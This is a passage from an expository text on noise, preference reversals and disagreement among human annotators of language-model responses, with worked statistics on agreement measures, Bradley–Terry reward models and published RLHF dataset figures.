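Ghafouri and colleagues argue that existing methods are not enough to handle inconsistency, because the four categories need different treatment, such as removing an answer or rewriting the question, and because inconsistency pushes ratings in one direction instead of cancelling out. They are responding to the suggestion that a developer could extend the Bradley–Terry model with a separate noise level for each annotator and each item, and let training estimate how much weight to give each answer.

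The second part of the answer is weak because it depends on the inconsistency ratio. The first part is right about how to collect data but less convincing about training. Random answers from annotators with no opinion on a pair cancel out. They shrink the gaps between scores when mixed with real preferences, but a model that estimates noise for each annotator and item could correct for this with enough repeated answers.

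A richer noise model fails when annotators without an opinion share a habit, such as clicking the first or longer response. Raising the noise level does not remove the resulting bias, so the developer has to model the habit explicitly or show the pair again with the order or length changed.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be worth training on, but they object to cases where the answers depend on surface wording or presentation order. They leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency produces a better reward model.

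### Fatigue, mood and drifting standards

Random variation changes with every judgment, but other influences last for hours or months. An annotator may be irritable all afternoon, skim long responses at the end of a shift, or gradually become stricter about factual errors. Repeating a judgment removes such an influence only if it has changed since the first judgment.

| Reason the answer changes | Repeats in one session | Repeats on different days |
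|---|---|---|
| Random variation | averages out | averages out |
| Mood that varies from day to day | remains | averages out |
| Fatigue late in a shift | remains if all repeats come late | remains if all repeats come late |
| Drift in standards | mostly remains | gives a mixture of old and new standards |

Suppose an annotator's ratings of the difference between two responses vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the annotator's mood shifts all ratings of that pair on a given day by the same amount, and that this shift varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single rating then has a typical error of √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12. Averaging ten ratings from one day reduces the error to 0.59, and no number of additional ratings that day could reduce it below 0.5. Averaging one rating from each of ten days reduces it to 0.35.

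Using many annotators averages out the effects of their independent moods, but it does not remove a bias that they all share. If all annotators work long shifts and favour shorter responses when tired, collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the estimate of their preferences more precise but leaves the bias in place. Distressing material could likewise shift the judgments of everyone who works through it.

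Developers can look for these influences by varying the time between the two answers. Purely random variation gives the same test–retest agreement after an hour as after a month, while mood and drift make agreement fall over time, as it did in the gambling experiment. Developers can also check the direction of the changes. If an annotator's choice probabilities are stable, switches from the longer response to the shorter one should be about as common as switches back. If 20 of 25 changes go towards the shorter response, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 250 times.

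Answers on a retest may be worse than the original ones. Amidei cites Krippendorff's warning that extra work encourages carelessness, distraction and lower standards when people are tired. Amidei suggests looking for circular preferences within a single session instead.

For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each annotator then has 100 repeats, enough to estimate a test–retest agreement of 75% to within about 8 percentage points. The paper's suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator is too low for decisions about individuals. With 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 19 points, so an annotator with 75% agreement is hard to distinguish from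 one who answers by coin flip.

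## Preference reversals when the question is asked differently

Annotators who give the same answer every time they see a pair may still contradict it when the question is asked differently. Someone might pick Thorough over Brief when comparing them side by side, yet give Brief the higher score when rating the two responses on separate days. Psychologists call this a **preference reversal**. It matters for training because developers often build preference pairs from ratings and treat those pairs as if annotators had compared the responses directly.

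### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The classic reversals come from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, constructed pairs of bets with nearly equal average payouts, such as:

- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

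In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair and marked how strongly they preferred it. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket to play each one and named the lowest price they would sell the ticket for. The table combines their answers for six pairs.

| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the long shot |
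|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safer bet about half the time but rarely asked a higher price for it than for the long shot. After choosing the safer bet, they asked more for the long shot 83% of the time, but after choosing the long shot, they asked more for the safer bet only 6% of the time.

Random mistakes don't explain this pattern well. They can move the share of students choosing an option towards 50% but not past it, so if the prices reflected the students' true preferences, their choices must have been close to random. Yet the students described their preferences as close to "strong" on average, and those who reversed felt as strongly as those who did not.

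The effect also persisted when people thought carefully and played for real money. In a later experiment, 14 students chose between the bets in each pair three times and priced each bet three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. They then played the bets for money. In 32% of the final answers, a student chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, compared with 5% for the opposite reversal.

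In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, one student chose the safer bet over the long shot all three times but priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating either question alone would never have revealed the contradiction, because the student ranked the bets the same way every time within each format.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, whereas they have no such starting point when choosing between bets. An experiment with 49 other pairs of bets supports this. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more often people bid more for the long shot (a correlation of 0.55), but relative prize size had almost no correlation with their choices (−0.03). Possible losses affected choices but not bids.

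*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Grether and Plott, 1979) found that reversals were more common when people played for real money, although critics have since questioned whether the usual way of counting reversals supports that conclusion. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic) also found reversals among Las Vegas casino patrons, including for bets that lose money on average.

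### Circular preferences or misleading prices

Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but would sell the safer bet for $3.80 and the long shot only for $6. If both prices are accurate, their preferences are circular. They prefer the long shot to $5, $5 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. Alternatively, the prices may not match what the person would choose between each bet and cash. This would violate **procedure invariance**, the principle that equivalent ways of asking about a preference should put the options in the same order.

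Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, distinguished between the two explanations by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum. If the sum lies between the person's prices for the two bets, as $5 does here, these extra choices show what causes the contradiction.

| Long shot or $5 | Safer bet or $5 | Explanation | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
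| long shot | $5 | circular preferences | 10% |
| $5 | $5 | price of the long shot too high | 66% |
| long shot | safer bet | price of the safer bet too low | 6% |
| $5 | safer bet | both prices wrong | 18% |

About 90% of the reversals therefore violated procedure invariance, mostly because people overpriced the long shot. The method assumes that each choice reflects a real preference, so a careless answer can misclassify a reversal, but circular preferences could be the main cause only if a great many answers were careless.

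Tversky and colleagues attribute the overpricing to **scale compatibility**, meaning that people give more weight to amounts of money when they have to answer with an amount of money. If the same principle applied to annotation, annotators giving numerical scores would give more weight to qualities that are easy to count, such as the number of suggestions in a response.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) propose instead that people's impressions of the chances and payoffs stay the same, but the task changes how they combine them. Under some conditions, people add the two impressions when rating a bet's attractiveness and multiply them when pricing it. Suppose the safer bet scores 10 for its chances and 2 for its payoff, and the long shot scores 4 and 6. Adding puts the safer bet ahead, 12 to 10, but multiplying puts the long shot ahead, 24 to 20.

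### Imprecise preferences

These explanations assume that people have a definite impression of each bet. *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Butler and Loomes, 2007) starts instead from the uncertainty many people have about their own choices and valuations.

Someone might be sure only that the safer bet is worth between $3 and $4 to them, and the long shot between $2 and $9. The safer bet's range is narrower because nobody would value it above its $4 prize. If this person names a random price from each range, the long shot gets the higher price about 79% of the time, even if they would choose the safer bet when asked to pick between the two.

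Imprecision can also produce the opposite reversal. If a researcher asks what chance of winning $16 would be as good as each bet, the answer for the long shot can't sensibly exceed 33%. The safer bet has a different prize, so people are less sure which chance matches it and may name a high one. They could then choose the long shot but name a higher chance for the safer bet. Butler and Loomes examined reversals in both directions and found that their model accounts for both.

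Scale compatibility also predicts this change of direction, because people should give more weight to chances when they have to answer with a chance. The opposite reversal alone is therefore not enough to choose between the two explanations. Testing whether people with less precise preferences reverse more often would be more informative, which is why Butler and Loomes measured imprecision directly.

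The explanation matters to developers because it affects which pairs are at risk. If imprecision is the main cause, reversals should be most common on pairs that annotators struggle to compare, including incomparable ones. A bias from the response scale could also affect pairs with a clear winner. The students' strong preferences seem to support the response-scale explanation, but someone can be confident about which bet to play while having only a vague idea of its price.

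### Seeing options together or one at a time

One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said that the value of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something." Choosing and pricing use different response scales, and people also choose between bets side by side but price them one at a time. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) therefore distinguishes the response scale from whether people evaluate the options jointly or separately.

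Switching between joint and separate evaluation can cause a reversal even when the scale stays the same. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), 116 students said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Students who saw only one offered more if it was the smaller, undamaged one. The difference in separate evaluation was weak (p = 0.1), but the change between joint and separate evaluation was highly significant.

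In a second experiment, 112 students proposed salaries for two programmers who would work in a language called KY:

| | 70 KY programs written, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | 10 KY programs written, grade average 4.9 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average salary when students saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Average salary when students saw one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee attributes these results to how easy each feature is to evaluate on its own. A torn cover is a defect, and students know what a grade of 4.9 means. But few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, or whether 70 programs is a lot of experience, until they see another number to compare it with. So when people evaluate options separately, they give more weight to features that are easy to judge, whether or not those features are important.

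People who evaluate options separately can even favour one that is clearly worse. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a dinner set with 24 intact pieces more favourably than one with the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw the two sets together.

An annotator who reads only Brief may similarly give it a high score because it is clear and kind. Brief doesn't mention the deposit, but this is hard to notice until Thorough appears beside it. Some factual errors are also hard to notice without a comparison. For example, a wrong notice period can look plausible until another response gives a different one.

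Better instructions could make separate ratings more informative. Hsee and colleagues describe two applicants who score 610 and 590 on an admissions test. Evaluators who know only that the average is 500 will tend to regard both applicants as good, but those who know that scores run from 550 to 650 can see that the 20-point difference is substantial. Developers could give annotators similar context by providing sample responses for each point on the scale. However, the choice of samples would influence the ratings, so changing them mid-project would make earlier and later scores hard to compare.

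### Ratings and comparisons of model responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early comparison of ratings and rankings of language model responses. Preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with direct rankings about 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. Models trained on rankings did better than models trained on ratings when evaluators ranked the responses, but not when they rated them.

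Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people judge responses both individually and in pairs. They took 720 dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, each with two possible responses, and recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. In one task, annotators rated single responses from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose one or neither, and said how large the difference was. The annotators did the two tasks at different times, with the items in a new order. Two people judged each dialogue.

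To compare the formats, the researchers turned each annotator's two ratings into a preference and counted equal ratings as a tie. The table shows how often two sets of answers matched.

| Answers compared | Same answer | Winner in one, tie in the other | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator, ratings and choices | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Two annotators, both using ratings | 54% | 32% | 14% |
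| Two annotators, both making choices | 59% | 22% | 19% |

Annotators picked opposite winners in the two formats for only about one pair in eight. Most other mismatches involved a tie in one format, perhaps partly because a five-point scale is coarse. An annotator who considers one response slightly better may still give both a 4.

Dsouza and Kovatchev find no evidence for developers' common assumption that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. They also conclude that the two formats measure different things, partly because annotators agreed less across formats than within one. But agreement was lower across formats only after they removed the items on which annotators disagreed most, which is bound to raise agreement within each format. On the full data, annotators matched their own answers in the other format slightly more often than they matched another person's answers in the same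 format.

The study also did not repeat either task, so we can't tell how much of the 40% mismatch came from the format and how much from ordinary wavering. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, agreement was only 68% with the format unchanged. That retest included only pairs with a winner in the first round, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that wavering could account for much of the mismatch.

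The experiments with bets provide much stronger evidence that the format matters, because most reversals went in one direction. A similar test for responses would check whether reversals between formats depend on a feature of the text, such as its length. If annotators who change their minds usually favour the longer response in comparisons and the shorter one in ratings, wavering is unlikely to explain the reversals.

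Annotators also disagreed on different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev call an item ambiguous if two annotators' scores differ by at least three points. They found an overlap of only 25% between the ambiguous items in the two formats. A developer who uses ratings to remove difficult pairs will therefore miss many that are difficult in comparisons.

Merging the two sets of answers barely changed overall agreement, which went from 0.44 to 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Among the pairs that were unambiguous in the comparison task, agreement fell from 0.72 to 0.55.

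### Explanations for choices that annotators never made

Some projects, including Nvidia's, have annotators explain their answers. Wu tested whether a specific explanation shows that there was a good reason for the choice. The experiment was on **choice blindness**, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice with another option.

The 50 participants, recruited online, each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After 10 of the choices, participants saw a new page with one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four of those pages showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

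The justifications fell into four groups:

| Justification | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the participant's original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the substituted response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the responses were swapped, the participant praised the other one as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. Justifications for unnoticed swaps did not differ from ordinary ones in length or writing time. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the annotator chose the response for that reason.

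The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were baseless. Participants never chose again, so it couldn't measure test–retest agreement, which Wu leaves to future work. The page with the swap showed only one response, without an A or B label, so participants could miss the change because they had forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they chose, even if they had a good reason for choosing it.

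The justifications suggest that many choices had a basis. Of the 111 justifications that matched one of the responses and didn't mention a swap, 62% matched the original choice. Participants seem to have remembered what they liked about it even while looking at the other response.

The 9% figure may also understate how many people noticed something. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly mentioned it, so criticizing the substituted response did not count. By the end of the study, 40% of participants had shown some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who never objected during the task described them afterwards. Some may have taken the swap for a technical fault or preferred not to complain.

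The 91% of swaps that drew no objection is not an error rate for preference labels, because in ordinary annotation the software records the choice before anyone asks for a reason, and nobody replaces it. Wu's label-flipping experiment shows how reward models respond to wrong labels, not how often annotators produce them. The swaps are more relevant to projects that revise labels after annotators discuss or explain them. Earlier studies found that people who accepted a swap sometimes changed their later preferences to match it, so a mistaken record could influence the revised label.

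Wu also tested 15 language models as judges by falsely telling them they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but they could check their earlier answers, which were still in the conversation. When the earlier answer contained only a label, without reasoning, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models' explanations therefore call for the same caution as people's.

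### Combining ratings and comparisons in one dataset

Suppose annotators pick Thorough over Brief 75% of the time when they see both, but Thorough gets the higher score only 40% of the time when they rate the responses separately. The comparisons imply that Thorough's reward is 1.10 higher, while the ratings imply that Brief's is 0.41 higher. If a developer pools equal numbers of each, Thorough wins 57.5% of the pairs and its reward is 0.30 higher, which matches neither set of judgments. If three quarters of the pairs come from ratings, Brief comes out ahead. The reward model's ranking would therefore depend on the proportion of each kind of label the developer collected.

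Recording the format of every label makes it possible to correct for this. A developer could extend the Bradley–Terry model as follows:

P(A over B in format f) = σ( s_f × [r_A − r_B + b_f × (x_A − x_B)] )

Here *x* is a feature such as length, b_f is the extra weight that the feature gets in format *f*, and s_f is how consistent annotators are in that format. Adjusting for s_f is enough if ratings are only noisier than comparisons, but if ratings also favour shorter responses, the correction needs b_f too. To estimate either one reliably, the same annotators need to judge a set of pairs in both formats and repeat some judgments within each format, which measures how often they change their answers.

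The formula still needs one format as the standard, with *s* fixed at 1 and *b* at 0. Both formats record real judgments, so the data can't determine which should be the standard. The choice depends on how the developer will use the scores.

Comparisons suit reward models used to choose between responses to the same prompt, which is the task in best-of-N selection and most policy training. Comparisons also make omissions and conflicting facts easier to see. However, they can give weight to differences that no user would notice, because chatbot users normally see one response at a time.

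Separate ratings are closer to that experience, so they better predict whether users will be satisfied with a response. They are worse for judging whether the response serves users well, because a user who sees only Brief may not realize that it leaves out the deposit.

Ratings are also necessary when a response has to meet a minimum standard. If both responses to a medical question are dangerous, an annotator who is forced to choose still has to pick one, whereas separate ratings let them reject both.

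## Measuring and modelling disagreement between annotators

Annotators who answer consistently, and in the same format, can still disagree with one another. Developers usually summarize this disagreement in one number for the whole dataset, then train on majority labels or on everyone's pooled answers. The number depends heavily on how they calculate it, and the same value can result from people who waver, pairs that are nearly tied, or groups with opposed tastes.

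### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

**Raw agreement** is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same answer. Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 100 pairs and must pick the left or the right response each time:

| | Ben picks left | Ben picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Ana picks left | 33 | 17 |
| Ana picks right | 20 | 30 |

They agree on 63 pairs, so their raw agreement is 63%. Some of these matches would occur even if neither had read the responses. Ana picks left 50% of the time and Ben 53%, so unrelated answers would match on 0.50 × 0.53 + 0.50 × 0.47 = 50% of pairs. **Cohen's kappa** measures how far the annotators get from chance towards perfect agreement:

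κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26

A kappa of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The same raw agreement can give very different kappas. With a tie button and three equally common answers, chance agreement falls to 33%, and 63% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.45. Without the tie button, if Ana and Ben both picked the right-hand response 80% of the time, they would match on 68% of pairs by chance, and 63% agreement would give a kappa of −0.16.

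On a graded scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes distant answers more than neighbouring ones:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa squares the distance between the two annotators' ratings. Nvidia codes its six ratings as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. If the distances are calculated from these codes, the penalty is 36 when two annotators call opposite responses "much better" and 4 when they call opposite responses "slightly better". The penalty is also 4 when one annotator calls a response "slightly better" and the other calls the same response "much better", so weighted kappa can treat a disagreement about which response is better as no worse than one about how much better it is.

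**Krippendorff's alpha** has a similar form:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It calculates expected disagreement by randomly pairing answers pooled from all annotators, whereas kappa uses each annotator's own rates. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if each judged only some of the comparisons. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had 288 people choose the more persuasive of two arguments for banning single-use plastics. Pairs of participants agreed 56% of the time, so they disagreed 44% of the time. Chance disagreement in a balanced forced choice is about 50%, so alpha should be about 1 − 0.44/0.50 = 0.12, close to the reported 0.118.

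### Published agreement figures

Early RLHF projects reported raw agreement. The first three rows of the table come from OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, InstructGPT, and Anthropic's first assistant dataset. Later projects often report a weighted kappa. For Nvidia's data, *HelpSteer2* (2024) gives figures for separate ratings, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives them for comparisons of the same responses.

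MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 10,461 pairs. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, and *ResponseRank* describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the dataset's kappa in *Diverging Preferences*.

| Data | Who judged | Possible answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | researchers and hired annotators | which summary is better | 77% between the groups, 73% among researchers |
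| InstructGPT, 2022 | hired annotators | ranking of four to nine responses | 73% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | researchers and crowdworkers | forced choice | about 63% |
| Yan and colleagues, 2024 | trained staff and outside annotators | better, same, worse | 70% |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness, 2024 | up to five people per response | 1 to 5 | κ = 0.47 at first, 0.79 in the final data |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | three to five people per pair | six steps, no tie | κ = 0.49 at first, 0.88 in the final data |
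| MultiPref, 2024 | two crowdworkers and two experts per pair | five steps, with a tie | κ = 0.27 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | three to five people per pair | six steps, no tie | κ = 0.89 after filtering |
| Bamberger and colleagues, 2026 | 288 people, 50 pairs | forced choice | 56%, α = 0.12 |

Nvidia's agreement score in the table is three times MultiPref's, mostly because Nvidia filtered its data. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference. Keeping the three closest answers per pair, and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average rounded to zero, which were 22% of the samples, raised it further to 0.878.

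Keeping only the answers closest to each other would produce agreement even if the answers were random. If five people each flip a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will always match, so keeping only three matching choices gives perfect agreement on every pair of answers. Wang and colleagues calculated the 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference after the same kind of filtering, and they credit it partly to this step and partly to strict recruitment and quality control. The figure measures agreement among the remaining labels, not how often a new annotator would agree with them.

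The company that hires the annotators may also affect how strong a preference they report. Scale AI supplied the annotators for HelpSteer3's general, science and coding pairs, and their preferences cluster around "better" for one response or the other. A different company, Translated, supplied the annotators for the multilingual pairs, and their preferences cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give firmer judgments, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less.

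### Ties against winners

If one annotator marks a tie and another picks a winner, raw agreement counts this as a full disagreement. Such cases can be more common than those where annotators pick opposite winners. In Yan and colleagues' comparison of trained staff and outside annotators, they made up 85% of the disagreement between the two groups. When both groups picked a winner, they picked the same one about 92% of the time.

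Annotators differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied judgments of aesthetic quality, not of written responses, individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Annotators who called more ties agreed less with the consensus.

Rules for handling ties can also change how much two groups seem to disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers. The two experts on each pair gave different answers for 50.1% of pairs, so Jha needed a rule for turning split answers into one label. Depending on the rule, experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs.

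To avoid choosing a rule, Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs but chose opposite winners on only 9.2%, so in most of the differences one group again called a tie and the other chose a winner. The comparison doesn't show that experts have different standards. If all four people had the same 75.5% chance of choosing one particular response in each pair, and nobody could call a tie, two unanimous groups would choose opposite winners 17% of the time by chance.

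These disagreements mostly cancel out when researchers average over many pairs. Experts and crowdworkers ranked MultiPref's six language models in the same order. Jha estimates, however, that switching between the two groups would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time, because the models would be closer together. A reward model trains on labels for individual pairs, so a stable ranking of six models is weak evidence of the quality of its training data.

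### Why one agreement figure cannot identify its cause

An agreement of 63% fits at least three very different situations:

- **Wavering.** Every annotator has a 75.5% choice probability on every pair. Two answers then match with probability 0.755² + 0.245² = 63%.
- **Clear pairs and coin flips.** Everyone agrees on 26% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 74%. Agreement is 26% + 74% × ½ = 63%.
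- **Opposed tastes.** On every pair, 75.5% of people always choose one response and 24.5% always choose the other. Two randomly chosen people agree 63% of the time, although nobody ever wavers.

More measurements give different results in the three situations:

| | Wavering | Clear pairs and coin flips | Opposed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 63% | 63% | 100% |
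| Three people all agree | 44.5% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Five people all agree | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| Ten people all agree | 6% | 26% | 6% |

Test–retest agreement, the rate at which annotators repeat their own labels, helps identify disagreement caused by opposed tastes. Collecting many labels on the same pair makes it possible to distinguish moderate uncertainty across all pairs from a mixture of clear pairs and coin flips. Three labels per pair are too few for this, because in a forced choice the share of pairs with unanimous labels is always (3 × agreement − 1) / 2. Adding a third label therefore makes the estimate of agreement more precise but gives no new information about the cause of disagreement.

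A small experiment could tell these situations apart. Ten people could judge the same 200 pairs twice, on different days, which takes 4,000 judgments, compared with the more than 120,000 that Nvidia collected for HelpSteer3-Preference. In the first round, all ten would agree on about 12 pairs if everyone wavered, and on about 52 if some pairs were clear and people chose at random on the rest. A tie button would be a further check, because people who choose at random out of indifference should use it, while people with opposed tastes should not.

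The experiment also requires annotator identities. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) finds that researchers cannot tell from anonymous choices between two responses whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, ties hidden by the forced choice, or both.

Anonymous pairwise comparisons cannot always reveal how annotators disagree, however many are collected. Suppose half of annotators rank Thorough over Brief over Warm, and the other half rank them in the reverse order. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Asking each person to rank all three responses reveals the difference, because nobody in the divided population puts Brief first. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for collecting these three-way rankings when a dataset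 does not show which group each annotator belongs to.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) assumes that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own scores for the options. Under this assumption, repeating a comparison with the same user makes it possible to estimate their choice probability, and therefore how strongly they prefer one option to the other. A platform with millions of comparisons may still have few repeats from any one user.

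### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in the responses themselves. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. For HelpSteer2, they derived each annotator's preference from separate ratings, including ratings that Nvidia had filtered out, and found a kappa of 0.389.

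The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories of causes. A pair could belong to several.

| Type of cause | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
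| Refusal | safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | claimed inability to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | one response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Error | factual mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. In a HelpSteer2 pair, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduces itself as a server, and the other displays a command prompt.

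Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes and not mistakes. Their categories make this plausible but are not direct evidence of it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. Many pairs on which annotators agree must also differ in length, and the study doesn't report how many. Even if length did cause a disagreement, the annotators could have stable and opposite tastes, or each could waver because the trade-off between detail and reading time is close. Having each annotator judge the same pair several times would show which explanation is right.

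People who choose different winners may each find both responses acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's year of independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer. In the study, three Malaysian participants per prompt marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the responses were each acceptable to a majority of the participants.

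However, participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, so the observed 79% doesn't show that different cultural perspectives lie behind the answers. Picking a single winner does leave out responses that most participants accepted. Response C came first on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

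### How reward models score divided pairs

Reward models often favour one response clearly even when people do not. Zhang and colleagues trained several models and measured the size of the reward gap on three kinds of pairs. One of them learned to predict HelpSteer2's average helpfulness ratings:

| Kind of pair | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 1.57 |
| Divided, strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
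| Divided, all pairs | 1.22 |
| Most annotators see a tie | 0.86 |

The model thus treats a pair on which annotators strongly disagree much more like a clear win than a tie. Zhang and colleagues report the same tendency in Bradley–Terry models, including those trained on every annotator's answer instead of the majority answer.

Bradley–Terry models are less confident when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority label. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability the model gave its preferred response was 79% with majority labels and 67% with all labels. On pairs they agreed were ties, it was 66% and 58%. These averages are always above 50% because they use whichever response the model prefers, so even small errors in either direction raise them.

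AI judges have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues' language model judge named a winner about as often when MultiPref annotators were divided (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed on a winner (73.1%). A developer who tests with such a judge may penalize a model for a reasonable choice. Of the 50 prompts that seemed most divisive in the WildBench benchmark, 21 had one response that complied and another that refused. The benchmark's judge always preferred the response that complied.

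### Pooled labels and the Borda count

A Bradley–Terry model has to give each response one score, even when annotators want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what the score represents in that case. It uses the term **hidden context** for anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions.

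They prove that the scores rank responses by their **Borda count**, the average probability of winning against the other responses. The name comes from an equivalent voting rule. The argument has three steps:

1. Training stops when the gradient for each response is zero. This gradient adds up the actual win rate minus the predicted win rate against every opponent, so the two must be equal on average.
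2. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent. The response with the higher score therefore has the higher average predicted win rate.
3. The predicted averages equal the actual ones, so the scores put the responses in the order of their actual average win rates.

The proof assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite when one response always wins.

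Suppose 60% of annotators rank Thorough over Brief over Warm, and 40% rank Brief over Warm over Thorough:

| | Against Thorough | Against Brief | Against Warm | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Brief | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Warm | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

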